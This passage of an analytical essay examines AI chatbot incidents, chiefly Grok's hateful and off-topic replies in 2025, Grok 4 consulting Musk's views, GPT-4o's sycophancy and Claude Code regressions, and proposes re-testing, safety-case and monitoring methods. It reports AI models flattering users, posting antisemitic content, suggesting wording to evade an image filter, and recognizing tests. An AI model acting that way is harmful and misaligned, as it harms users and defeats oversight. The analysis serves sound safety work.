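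A commonly used classifier labeled about 5% of the people's own replies as toxic. The models produced few toxic replies when given only a political leaning. They produced more when given the 30 posts, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. The posts also made the replies more partisan. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, the share of replies that leaned Republican rose from about 45% to 95%. When it imitated people with no clear leaning, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

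Nudo and colleagues then checked whether the models merely copied the hostility in front of them. For a reply with toxicity score t, they calculated the share of the person's 30 posts that were no more toxic:

P(t) = (number of the 30 posts with a toxicity score of t or lower) / 30

A model that reproduced a person's usual range of toxicity would score about 0.5 on average. Most of the models scored higher, so they tended to exaggerate the toxicity of the people they imitated. Replies from Google's models often matched or exceeded the most toxic of the 30 posts. In a live thread, each exchange could start from a slightly more hostile example than the last, but Nudo and colleagues tested only single replies.

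Both conditions included the conversation, but the models stayed mostly civil when they had no examples of the person's writing, so a political thread alone is not enough to make a model hostile. It also took material to imitate and an instruction to imitate it, which is roughly what the July line about tone added. The comparison is imperfect because the models imitated a particular person rather than the thread, and because the condition with more toxic replies added a username and a profile as well as the posts.

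Similar evidence comes from work on in-context examples, which are sample exchanges placed in the model's input. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a paper by Afonin and colleagues whose title states that narrow in-context examples can produce broadly misaligned language models. A model instructed to match the tone of a thread full of hostile posts may treat the posts as in-context examples, although they are not quite the same thing.

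Two collections of real conversations show that Grok's tone follows its users', though neither involved varying an instruction. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. In all five products, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic answers. The rank correlations were between 0.45 and 0.66 with one toxicity detector and between 0.45 and 0.63 with another. Mirroring is one explanation, but the same correlation would appear if some users asked for obscene stories and the chatbots wrote them. A line telling the bot to match the user's tone would strengthen a tendency already common among chatbots.

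The other collection, *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), covers the reply bot itself. It contains 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025. A toxicity detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Three annotators read all 366 and found two common patterns. In some cases, the user had asked Grok to play a character. One request was to translate a post about floods in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with added swearing. In others, Grok had copied the user's own language. One person swore at the bot after asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and the bot replied with an accurate explanation full of profanity.

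The 0.09% is probably too low, and it is very weak evidence about July 8. The sample excludes posts that X or xAI had removed before the researchers collected it, and the researchers halved their sampling rate during July. They ran the detector on seven languages, which did not include Polish. The detector also found no identity attacks in a period that includes the antisemitic replies. Either those replies were missing from the sample or the detector did not recognize them, which is quite possible for coded phrases such as "every damn time".

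Grok did not always mirror its users either. In a thread about a supposed Hitler speech, a user insulted Grok and asked how a cartoon queen would deal with "jewish subversion". Grok gave a cheerful answer about the cartoon and dismissed the phrase as "conspiracy stuff". Migliarini and colleagues do not report how often Grok resisted like this, so their report can't be used to estimate how strongly it imitates its users.

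### A new line that outweighs an older safeguard

A long system prompt can contain conflicting instructions, as the bot's did in July. The published prompt called for a formal manner, while the revived text called for matching the user's tone. The reply bot has to answer immediately, without asking which instruction to follow as a person might, and its developers may never have specified which should take priority.

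*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a rough consensus among developers that instructions in the system prompt apply throughout a conversation and override conflicting instructions in other messages. This rule protects a safeguard from a hostile user, but not from another line in the same system prompt, because both have the same rank. On July 8, xAI's own code added the instructions that xAI later blamed, so a model that followed this ranking perfectly could still have obeyed them. Models also don't follow the ranking perfectly. Neumann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models often struggled with complex constraints, particularly in long conversations.

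Usama and Chang's measurements offer some indirect support for the idea that safeguards in a prompt are easily outweighed. Their safety lines altered hardly more of the model than a minimal prompt did, while persona lines altered about half of the layers. They conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. But they asked general questions about facts, reasoning and creative writing, so the safety lines may have had little effect only because there were no dangerous requests to refuse. The same explanation could apply to their finding that a line telling the model it had no restrictions produced nearly the same pattern across layers as the safety lines did. A fairer test would use requests that the model ought to refuse.

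None of these studies measures how often a model fails when its prompt contains both a safeguard and a new line that conflicts with it. That would take four versions of the prompt: one with neither line, one with only the safeguard, one with only the new line, and one with both. Suppose the safeguard alone reduces the rate of hateful replies from 2% to 0.1%, and adding a line about being engaging brings it back to 2%. The new line has then cancelled the safeguard, unless the new line alone produces a rate of 20%, in which case the safeguard is still preventing most of the hateful replies. Comparing only the old and new prompts would not distinguish these cases, because the rate rises from 0.1% to 2% in both.

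Existing studies can also hide the effect. Neumann and colleagues included "Don't refuse to answer the question" in every system prompt they tested, presumably to avoid gaps in their data. Because they never tested a prompt without this line, they could not measure how much it weakened the models' safeguards. The reply bot's July prompt had a similar line against refusing users.

### Which explanation fits May and July

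Unless the edit explicitly ordered the bot to bring up South Africa everywhere, the May replies fit best with the bot obeying an instruction outside its proper scope. A new persona should have changed the bot's voice throughout, but it gave the baseball statistics in its usual manner before turning to farm murders. Mirroring doesn't explain the reply in a thread about a small pig, which contained nothing for the bot to mirror. The edit may have weakened the standing instruction to be neutral, but many replies still presented two sides, so that instruction seems to have had some effect.

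The Holocaust reply of May 15 differs because the user raised the subject. It looks more like the effect of an instruction about Grok's character, such as "You are extremely skeptical". An instruction like that isn't limited to any subject, so it applies to the records of a genocide as much as to a rumor on X.

For July, mirroring and a change of persona are both plausible, and they probably reinforced each other. The line about tone can explain the insults to rival Polish politicians, but it can't easily explain the neo-Nazi code, which no user had introduced. A blunt, provocative persona eager to engage could explain the code if the texts from which the model learned that style also contained such codes. xAI's statement that the bot ignored its core values to be engaging describes the third part of the explanation, in which a new line outweighs a safeguard. That part has the least experimental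 support. None of these explanations accounts for the replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood, which came before the lines were revived.

No published experiment appears to have reproduced either incident on the original system. None of the studies above used Grok 3, the model involved in both incidents, though Kröger and Barkett tested its replacement, Grok 4. To reproduce the incidents, an outsider would need access to Grok 3 as it ran at the time and to the code that assembled each thread and its search results. The text of the May edit is also missing, and the demonstration reported by Talking Points Memo used the researchers' own wording. xAI's ablations presumably reproduced some of the July replies, but the company published no rates.

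## Similar changes in later Grok versions and at other companies

Outsiders can also compare the incidents of May and July 2025 with later failures at xAI and with failures at other companies. This helps show whether such problems are specific to xAI and whether they come only from prompt changes.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the day after it switched off the reply bot. Within about two days, users found that the new model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before it answered contested questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to Gizmodo, a caption read "Considering Elon Musk's views", and the chatbot went through 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before it replied "Israel".

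In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports the same result on his first attempt. He then asked Grok 4 to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt called for sources that represent all parties. His best guess was that the model "knows" it is "Grok 4 built by xAI", because the prompt opens with those words, and has learned that Musk owns xAI. He suggested that it therefore looks for Musk's opinion when a user asks for its own.

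Grok's responses to small changes in the question support this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". The Decoder found that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked about subjects such as abortion, but not when asked about the best type of mango. On July 15, xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison, writing that the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company".

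If this is right, one of the most innocuous lines in the prompt set off the searches. xAI had used the same wording for Grok 3 in May, apparently without this effect. In the May and July incidents, xAI added new text to the prompt and, as far as anyone knows, left the weights unchanged, whereas here it used an existing line with a new model. Deleting the line and repeating the question would be a simple test, but neither Willison nor xAI reported trying it.

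### How "MechaHitler" came back through search

Grok 4 also gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. No published instruction asked for this either, and xAI's explanation describes a loop:

1. On July 8, the old reply bot calls itself MechaHitler in a thread.
2. Users and news sites repeat the name, so X and the web fill with text that connects it to Grok.
3. Someone asks Grok 4 for its surname. It doesn't have one, so it searches.
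4. The search results enter the model's input, and the model copies the name into its answer.
5. Screenshots of the answer give later searches more to find.

In the earlier notation, the name arrives in c, the retrieved material, so neither the prompt s nor the weights w has to contain it. By then xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for the July 8 incident and replaced the model. Undoing an edit restores the configuration, but the chatbot can still find what was published online as a result of the edit. Deleting the original posts doesn't help much, since the press coverage remains.

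xAI patched both problems through the prompt. One new line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". Another, which Willison (2025) quotes in a separate post, covered questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences. For these, xAI told the model that third-party sources "cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching. The company later added "even when asked", presumably because the first wording left room for users who requested a search.

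The second patch interrupts the loop before the fourth step, but it is broad. News reports about July 8 are third-party sources on Grok's behavior, so a model that follows the instruction literally would disregard accurate articles when a user asks what happened that day. Nobody has reported this, but a test limited to the surname question would miss this kind of unintended effect. xAI did not consider the prompt a complete fix for the Musk searches, since it was also working on a fix to the model.

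### The praise of Musk in November 2025

In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly on X. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that it called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness", ranked him above the basketball player LeBron James for fitness and said he was smarter than Einstein. Many of the replies soon disappeared. Musk wrote that users had manipulated Grok through "adversarial prompting", which means deliberately wording requests to get a model to do something its developer does not want.

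This resembles his first explanation of the July replies and has the same weakness. The Daily Beast pointed out that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok appeared to volunteer the praise. Some users probably tried to trick Grok into giving praise once the joke had spread, but that wouldn't explain its answers to neutral questions.

Another possible cause is a new model, Grok 4.1, which xAI released days before the replies began, as Complex's *Grok Glazingly Argues Elon Musk Is More Fit Than LeBron James* notes. Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change* also reports that xAI responded with a prompt edit on GitHub that limited the bot's use of older posts by Musk and xAI as context, though Particle.news is a news aggregator. Even if that report is accurate, the edit does not identify the cause, because xAI had already used prompt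 edits in July to compensate for a fault that it traced partly to the model. The company does not appear to have published a post-mortem, and the new weights, an unpublished instruction, retrieved posts and users' wording all remain possible causes.

If the July line about independent analysis was still in force, it did not prevent the praise. There was little reason to expect it to, because it stopped Grok from borrowing Musk's opinions but did not cover how Grok should rate him.

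### The instructions behind the image tool

In December 2025, xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users of X, and many used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that represents some of the victims, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

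Several lawsuits partly blame Grok's system prompt. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over images of herself. Her lawyers cite an instruction that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and another to "assume good intent", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). GDN Online reports that the prompt also barred Grok from helping people who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity".

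Much of this text was public before the lawsuits. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* described the safety rules on xAI's GitHub page. The rules prohibited sexual material involving children and gave that ban the highest priority. But they also instructed Grok to avoid worst-case assumptions and stated that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. This advice made the model less likely to treat a request as covered by the ban.

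The dates make it less likely that a prompt edit alone started the abuse. Ars Technica noted that xAI had last updated the rules two months earlier, before it opened the image tool to everyone. KQED reports that, until December, only premium subscribers could have Grok edit pictures in public threads. If the live prompt matched the file, the permissive wording stayed the same while the product changed.

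According to OpenClassActions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI*, the plaintiffs also allege that xAI failed to filter sexual material out of its training data, screen users' requests properly, or test the tool adequately before release. Asato's lawyers allege that xAI weakened earlier safety filters. Any of these failings could have led to similar images even under a stricter prompt.

The company may also have a second set of instructions, for rewriting user requests. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit*, Asato says the company admitted that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". This is her summary of its defense, but a rewriting stage would fit her lawyers' claim that one video showed things no user had requested. The instructions for that stage could matter more than the published safety rules.

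xAI denies liability. In its defense of October 29, 2026, it argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". In a statement to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, the company blamed "bad actors" and maintained that it had promptly tightened its protections. Virginia and Oregon nevertheless sued on November 23. Shortly before, Virginia's investigators could still get Grok to sexualize photographs of real people, and when a filter blocked a request, Grok suggested wording that got past it, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

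The prompt was permissive, but how much it contributed is unknown. Measuring that would require sending the same requests through the same image tool with and without the disputed lines and counting the refusals. None of the reports on the lawsuits describes such a test.

### OpenAI's flattering model

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, but a change to the model's weights caused it. On April 25, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it wanted to make the model's personality "more intuitive and effective". Instead, the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions.

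Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, gave the first explanation from inside the company, writing that the model had launched "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) then compared the prompts before and after OpenAI's first fix. The old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old instruction seemed to be the obvious cause. It also resembles the line about matching a post's tone that xAI blamed for Grok's hostile replies in July.

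OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause. Other observers reported that the line was in the prompt long before the flattery began.

The fix deleted one instruction and added another with the opposite effect, so the improvement could have come entirely from the new ban on flattery. A prompt can suppress behavior that it did not cause, so the improvement does not prove that the suspicious old line was to blame. That line may still have made the retrained model somewhat worse, but checking this would require running the same model with the line removed and no ban added. xAI's July ablations are better evidence in this respect because they removed text without adding an opposing instruction.

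OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Changes that look harmless individually can therefore interact badly in training as well as in a prompt.

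OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. User ratings were a particularly poor check, because people like being flattered and the model had partly learned to flatter from such ratings.

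By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night, which it said mitigated "much of the negative impact". It began to restore the old model on Monday, and the full rollback took about 24 hours.

### Anthropic's limit on length

Claude Code, a programming tool built on Anthropic's Claude models, offers the closest parallel to a well-meant prompt edit with an unintended effect. Users had complained since early March 2026 that its work was getting worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights.

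The prompt edit went live on April 16 with a new and rather wordy model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a test) and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. The company had found no decline in several weeks of testing the instruction. While investigating the complaints, it ran ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

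The edit and the new model arrived on the same day, so users of Opus 4.7 could not have told which was responsible for a change in behavior. The result for Opus 4.6 helps separate the two because that model's weights had not changed.

Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give its size or specify whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points. A gap that small is hard to detect. If the tool succeeds at about 70% of tasks and makes n independent attempts under each prompt, the standard error of the difference is

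SE = √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

The sample size n must be nearly 1,900 for a three-point gap to be twice this error. Running the same tasks under both prompts reduces the required n, but a small test could still easily miss the drop. Running many evaluations can also produce a drop by chance. With 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models declined on the same evaluation.

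The instruction probably caused harm by making the model write less, because a model that can't write out its reasoning between two tool calls has less to work from at the second one. Anthropic acknowledges that the verbosity of Opus 4.7 makes it "smarter on hard problems", which supports this explanation. It differs from the explanations proposed for Grok, in which the model applied an instruction outside its intended scope or took on a new persona. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes", so the instruction may have been less harmful alone.

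Anthropic's other two changes, one to a setting and one to code, did similar damage. On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays, knowing from its tests that this made the tool slightly less capable. It reversed the decision on April 7. On March 26, it updated the code to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug caused the code to keep discarding reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices.

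That bug is the nearest equivalent to xAI's code update of July 7, since both involved new code that unexpectedly changed what the model received. It got past human and automated code review and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

Even with a detailed post-mortem, outsiders could not verify everything. InfoQ (2026) reports that a Reddit user found the brevity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. This is one user's finding, and that user may have been running an old installation of the program.

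### Comparing the cases

| Case | What changed | Intended effect | Observed effect | Time to detection | How the cause was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | A "specific response on a political topic" | South Africa in unrelated replies | Same day | xAI did not explain |
| Grok, July 7–8, 2025 | Code that added old instructions | Not disclosed | Antisemitic and violent replies | Hours | Ablations |
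| Grok 4, July 2025 | New model with search | A more capable model | Searches for Musk's views; "MechaHitler" as surname | About two days | Users read the search logs; xAI investigated |
| Grok, November 2025 | Unclear; new model days earlier | Unclear | Extravagant praise of Musk | Unclear | No published finding |
| Grok images, December 2025 | Tool opened to all users | Wider access | Sexualized images of real people | By early January | Disputed in court |
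| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | A more intuitive personality | Flattery and validation | About two days | Internal review |
| Claude Code, March 4, 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Shorter delays | Less capable work | Soon after release; reversed after 34 days | Already a known trade-off |
| Claude Code, March 26, 2026 | Code that discards reasoning | Faster return to old sessions | Forgetfulness and repetition | Up to 15 days | Over a week of debugging |
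| Claude Code, April 16, 2026 | System prompt | Shorter text | 3% drop on one evaluation | Within four days | Ablations |

Only two of the nine cases clearly began with a system prompt edit, so broad, unwelcome changes in behavior are not limited to prompt edits. They also happen outside xAI. Anthropic reviewed and tested its brevity instruction for weeks and still missed the harm. McLaughlin's mistaken explanation shows that it is hard to identify the cause from the symptoms alone.

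xAI's cases do stand out for their severity. The content of the instructions probably explains part of this, since a limit on length is unlikely to make a coding tool praise Hitler, even if nobody tests it. The companies also reacted differently. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, whereas xAI's three promises in May 2025 did not include any testing.

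The table cannot show how often prompt edits go wrong. That rate would be

r = harmful edits / all edits

Published incidents don't show how often small prompt edits cause broad behavior changes. Some failures go unpublished, and companies rarely write about edits that worked. xAI edited one prompt four times in ten days, which suggests that the total number of edits is large. OpenAI's post-mortem has the same limitation for retraining, because it mentions five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch but examines one failure.

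The numerator is incomplete too, because a small loss of quality can continue for months without anyone connecting it to an edit.

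## What to re-test after a prompt edit

To catch such losses before users do, a developer has to decide which tests to repeat after each edit. Engineers who maintain safety-critical software face the same decision after each change, and some of their methods apply to prompts.

### Evidence gathered under the old prompt

When engineers change a system, they have to work out which claims in its safety case, and which supporting evidence, the change may have invalidated. This is called change impact analysis.

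Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed a way to automate part of it. Each piece of evidence carries a list of everything the engineers used to produce it, with version numbers. If the list contains inputs a₁, a₂, …, aₙ in versions v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, the evidence is out of date when

current version of aᵢ > vᵢ for at least one i

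In an example from Jaradat and colleagues, engineers have checked that the design of a truck's fuel monitoring software cannot get stuck. When they later merge two parts of the design, its version number changes and a tool flags the old check as suspect. The result may still be correct, but somebody has to review it. The researchers had not yet built this tool.

*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that marks each part of a safety case for revision, rechecking or reuse. The table applies those labels to an imaginary safety case for the reply bot after someone adds an instruction to match the tone of users' posts.

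| Claim | Evidence | Inputs to the evidence | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot writes in a formal manner | Graded replies | Weights, prompt, code, tools | Revise |
| The bot does not post hate speech in public threads | Graded replies to saved threads | Weights, prompt, code, tools | Recheck |
| The bot answers factual questions accurately | Graded replies | Weights, prompt, code, tools | Recheck |
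| The model refuses dangerous requests through the API | Tests without the bot's prompt | Weights, API prompt | Reuse |
| Staff can switch the bot off within ten minutes | Timed drill | Account controls, staffing | Reuse |

The analysis saves some re-testing because the last two items do not depend on the bot's prompt. But the system prompt is an input to every reply the bot gives, so any edit to it puts every test of the bot's behavior out of date.

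To narrow this down, the algorithm needs a model of how a change spreads from one part of the system to the next. Engineers can build one for a truck's software, but nobody can yet trace a sentence in a prompt through a language model's weights to a list of affected replies. A prompt edit is therefore an unscoped change by default, meaning that nobody can confine its effects in advance to a known set of behaviors.

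*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* shows that one added instruction can change a model's answers in many areas besides the one it targets. The researchers compared a Gemini model with an identical copy that was also instructed to adopt a certain trait. They repeated this for 36 traits, each time testing both copies with prompts about the other 35. On average, in 34.6 of those 35 areas, a second model could describe a difference between the copies' answers that held up statistically on fresh answers. The researchers had picked traits that show clearly in text, so a rule about date formats would probably affect fewer areas.

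Which inputs belong on the list depends on what the safety case covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro for leaving unclear whether the "AI model" was only the language model or also included its memory, tools and guardrails. xAI's statement that the July problem was independent of the underlying language model raises the same question. If a safety case covers only the weights, the July 7 code update did not affect any of its evidence. But people on X never use the weights by themselves, and *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that an application's output also depends on its retrieval modules and prompt templates. Under a safety case for the deployed configuration, every test of the bot's replies would have been suspect from 11 p.m. that night.

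A list with only the weights and the prompt file would have missed the July change, because the update did not alter that file. Another gap is that Jaradat and colleagues' rule applies to newer versions, but the revived instructions were old. A developer can close both gaps by saving the full text the model receives for a fixed set of posts and treating any difference in that text as a change.

A safety case that its owners update in this way is called a dynamic safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a pattern for one, whose main claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim with a formal change procedure, a comparison with the previous version, live measurements that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the updated case.

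The comparison in this pattern has a weakness. It requires "no statistically significant degradation", and a test that is small enough will almost never find any. Lee and colleagues use a stricter rule elsewhere, in which the developer first sets a tolerable increase δ and then shows with high confidence that

F(new) − F(old) ≤ δ

where F is the share of replies that fail. This forces the developer to run enough tests to rule out a larger increase. Even so, the result applies only to the kinds of posts in the test.

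### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a reply bot posts a million replies a day, evenly over 24 hours, and 5% of them are about politics. The developer edits the prompt to improve the political replies. The edit works, but it also makes the bot insult the user in 0.2% of its other replies. These figures are invented.

The developer tests the new prompt on political posts and finds no insults. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't find any either, because the insults occur elsewhere. After release, the bot writes 950,000 non-political replies a day. If the edit stays live for 16 hours, as the revived instructions did in July, the number of insults is

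950,000 × 0.002 × 16/24 ≈ 1,270

Now suppose the developer also tests n posts drawn at random from the non-political ones. The chance of seeing at least one insult is

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

With 500 posts, the chance is 63%. Raising it to 95% takes about 1,500. If the developer draws from all posts, including political ones, 500 posts give a 61% chance and reaching 95% takes about 1,575. That is only slightly more posts, and the developer doesn't have to sort them first.

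These figures assume that the grader catches every insult. If the grader misses one in five, the developer needs about 1,870 non-political posts. Even if 1,500 replies contain no insults, the developer can only be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2%, and a bot just under that rate would still insult almost 1,900 people a day.

The old prompt may have produced insults too, so a single insult in the test is weak evidence that the edit made them more common. If the rate rose from 0.1% of replies to 0.3%, the developer would need about 7,800 replies under each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

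Random posts are also not enough if the test leaves out the threads they came from. Suppose the bot is insulting only in threads where someone has already been abusive, that 1% of the non-political posts are in such threads, and that 20% of its replies there are insults. The overall rate is still 0.2%, but a single-turn test, which sends the bot each post by itself, will find no insults however many posts it includes. If the developer includes the threads, 1,500 random posts again give a 95% chance of finding at least one insult. A developer who deliberately selects abusive threads needs only 14 posts for the same chance.

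### Which checks would have caught May and July

The table judges each measure on the assumption that xAI had applied it to the live bot's full configuration.

| Measure | May 14 | July 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Version control over all instructions | No, but it would have sped up the repair | Yes, if it covered retired text |
| Comparison of old and new outputs | Yes, if nobody could skip it | Probably |
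| Broad random sweep | Yes, if nobody could skip it | Probably, depending on the failure rate |
| Replayed threads | Yes, though single posts would have sufficed | Very likely, with hostile threads |
| Staged release | Less damage | Less damage |
| Monitoring | Yes, if it tracked topics | Yes, within hours |
| Rollback | Less damage | Less damage, if it covered the code |

The May column is conditional because the person who made that edit bypassed xAI's review process. A test would have stopped the edit only if the software that updates the bot had blocked any prompt without a passing result.

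xAI already had version control, a record of every change, for the prompts it published on GitHub. In July, the trouble came from retired instructions that its code could still reach. Since a version history preserves deleted text anyway, a developer has little reason to leave old instructions in the live system.

The trading firm Knight Capital made a similar mistake in 2012. Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* quotes the findings of the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight had reused a flag that once activated an old function, called Power Peg, to activate new code instead. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, where Power Peg was still installed, and nobody checked the work. According to the SEC, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost over $460 million. The law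 firm WilmerHale notes that the SEC faulted Knight for having no controls to keep code it no longer meant to use from being activated.

A developer can check for revived prompt text without generating any replies from the model. The old and new code each assemble the model's input for a few hundred saved posts, and a program compares the two versions. On July 7, this check would have shown 11 extra lines if the fault had also occurred in the test setup.

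If the inputs differ, the next step is to have the bot answer the same posts under both configurations and compare the replies. This can reveal problems that a list of known faults would probably miss, such as mentions of South Africa in answers about baseball. The study of the 36 traits automates the comparison. One model reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference in plain words, and another checks the proposal on fresh answers without being told which version wrote them. This method describes how the answers changed, while Kröger and Barkett's similarity test shows only that they did. In every run, it correctly identified the added trait from answers in at least one unrelated area, and on average it did so in 65% of those areas.

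A broad re-test works better with real posts than with invented ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. They then compared the results with the model's behavior after release. Where the real frequency of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before.

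Williams and colleagues replaced the model, but a developer could use the same procedure to replace only the prompt. Their data give some reason to do so, because the frequency of the typical kind of misbehavior varied more while one model was in service than it did from one model to the next. They name system prompt updates as one possible influence on this result, though changes in what users asked may also have contributed.

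In their largest error, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the test setup and the live system. Tests of Grok's reply bot that loaded the prompt from its file would also have differed from the live system on July 7.

If one Grok reply in ten brought up South Africa in May, testing the edited prompt on 29 random posts would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one such reply. The July failure rate is unknown, but if it was one in 10,000, the same chance would have required about 30,000 posts. A random sample would at least have included Polish and Turkish posts in proportion to their real share, unlike a test that xAI's staff wrote in English.

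Replaying old threads would have been a more efficient test in July. xAI ran the threads that had triggered bad replies through the repaired bot only after the incident, but it could have built a similar collection beforehand. On Monday, for example, users had tried to provoke the bot about Polish politics and received neutral answers. Those threads would have been a good test that night because xAI already had the old configuration's replies for comparison.

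Replays are hard to compare with the original replies because search results change in between. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording what each tool returned and feeding the same results to the new version. This keeps the comparison fair and avoids any action on live systems, but it works less well if the new prompt makes the bot search for something else. It also can't reproduce a feedback loop in which the bot finds its own earlier posts. The paper's suggested batch of 50 recorded cases would have only about a 10% chance of showing a failure that occurs in 0.2% of replies.

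Real threads also make better tests than invented ones because models often recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass xAI's tests with simulated users and still misbehave on X.

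### Limiting the damage after release

In a staged release, the developer uses the new prompt for only a small share of requests at first. At 1% of traffic, the bot in the invented example would produce about 13 insults in 16 hours instead of 1,270. After roughly four hours, the developer would have a 95% chance of having at least one insult to review. After its own prompt edit went wrong, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable.

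A staged release works only if the developer measures the right thing. OpenAI tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Knight released its code in stages over several days, but the orders that exposed the mistake didn't arrive until August 1. For a public reply bot, the stages are not fully separate, because the old version will read threads that contain the new version's posts.

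Monitoring needs measurements with set thresholds. Zacchi (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, discusses safety performance indicators, which link a measurement from the running system to a claim in its safety case. When the measurement crosses its threshold, confidence in that claim falls. For the claim that the bot does not abuse people, the indicator could be the number of replies per hour that an automatic detector flags as abusive.

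Such a detector doesn't have to be very accurate. At a million replies a day, one that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies raises about 42 false alarms an hour. If it also flags four out of five insults, the edit in the example increases the total to about 105 alarms an hour, far beyond normal variation. A developer who stopped the bot after the first hour would limit the insults to about 80.

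An hourly count of hateful replies could well have revealed the July problem while most of xAI's staff were asleep. It might have missed the May problem, when many replies discussed "white genocide" in a balanced tone. Counting the replies that mentioned each subject would have caught it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a few canary cases, which are fixed questions that the developer keeps asking the live system, to detect a change in a model's character. A question about baseball statistics would have been enough to reveal the May problem.

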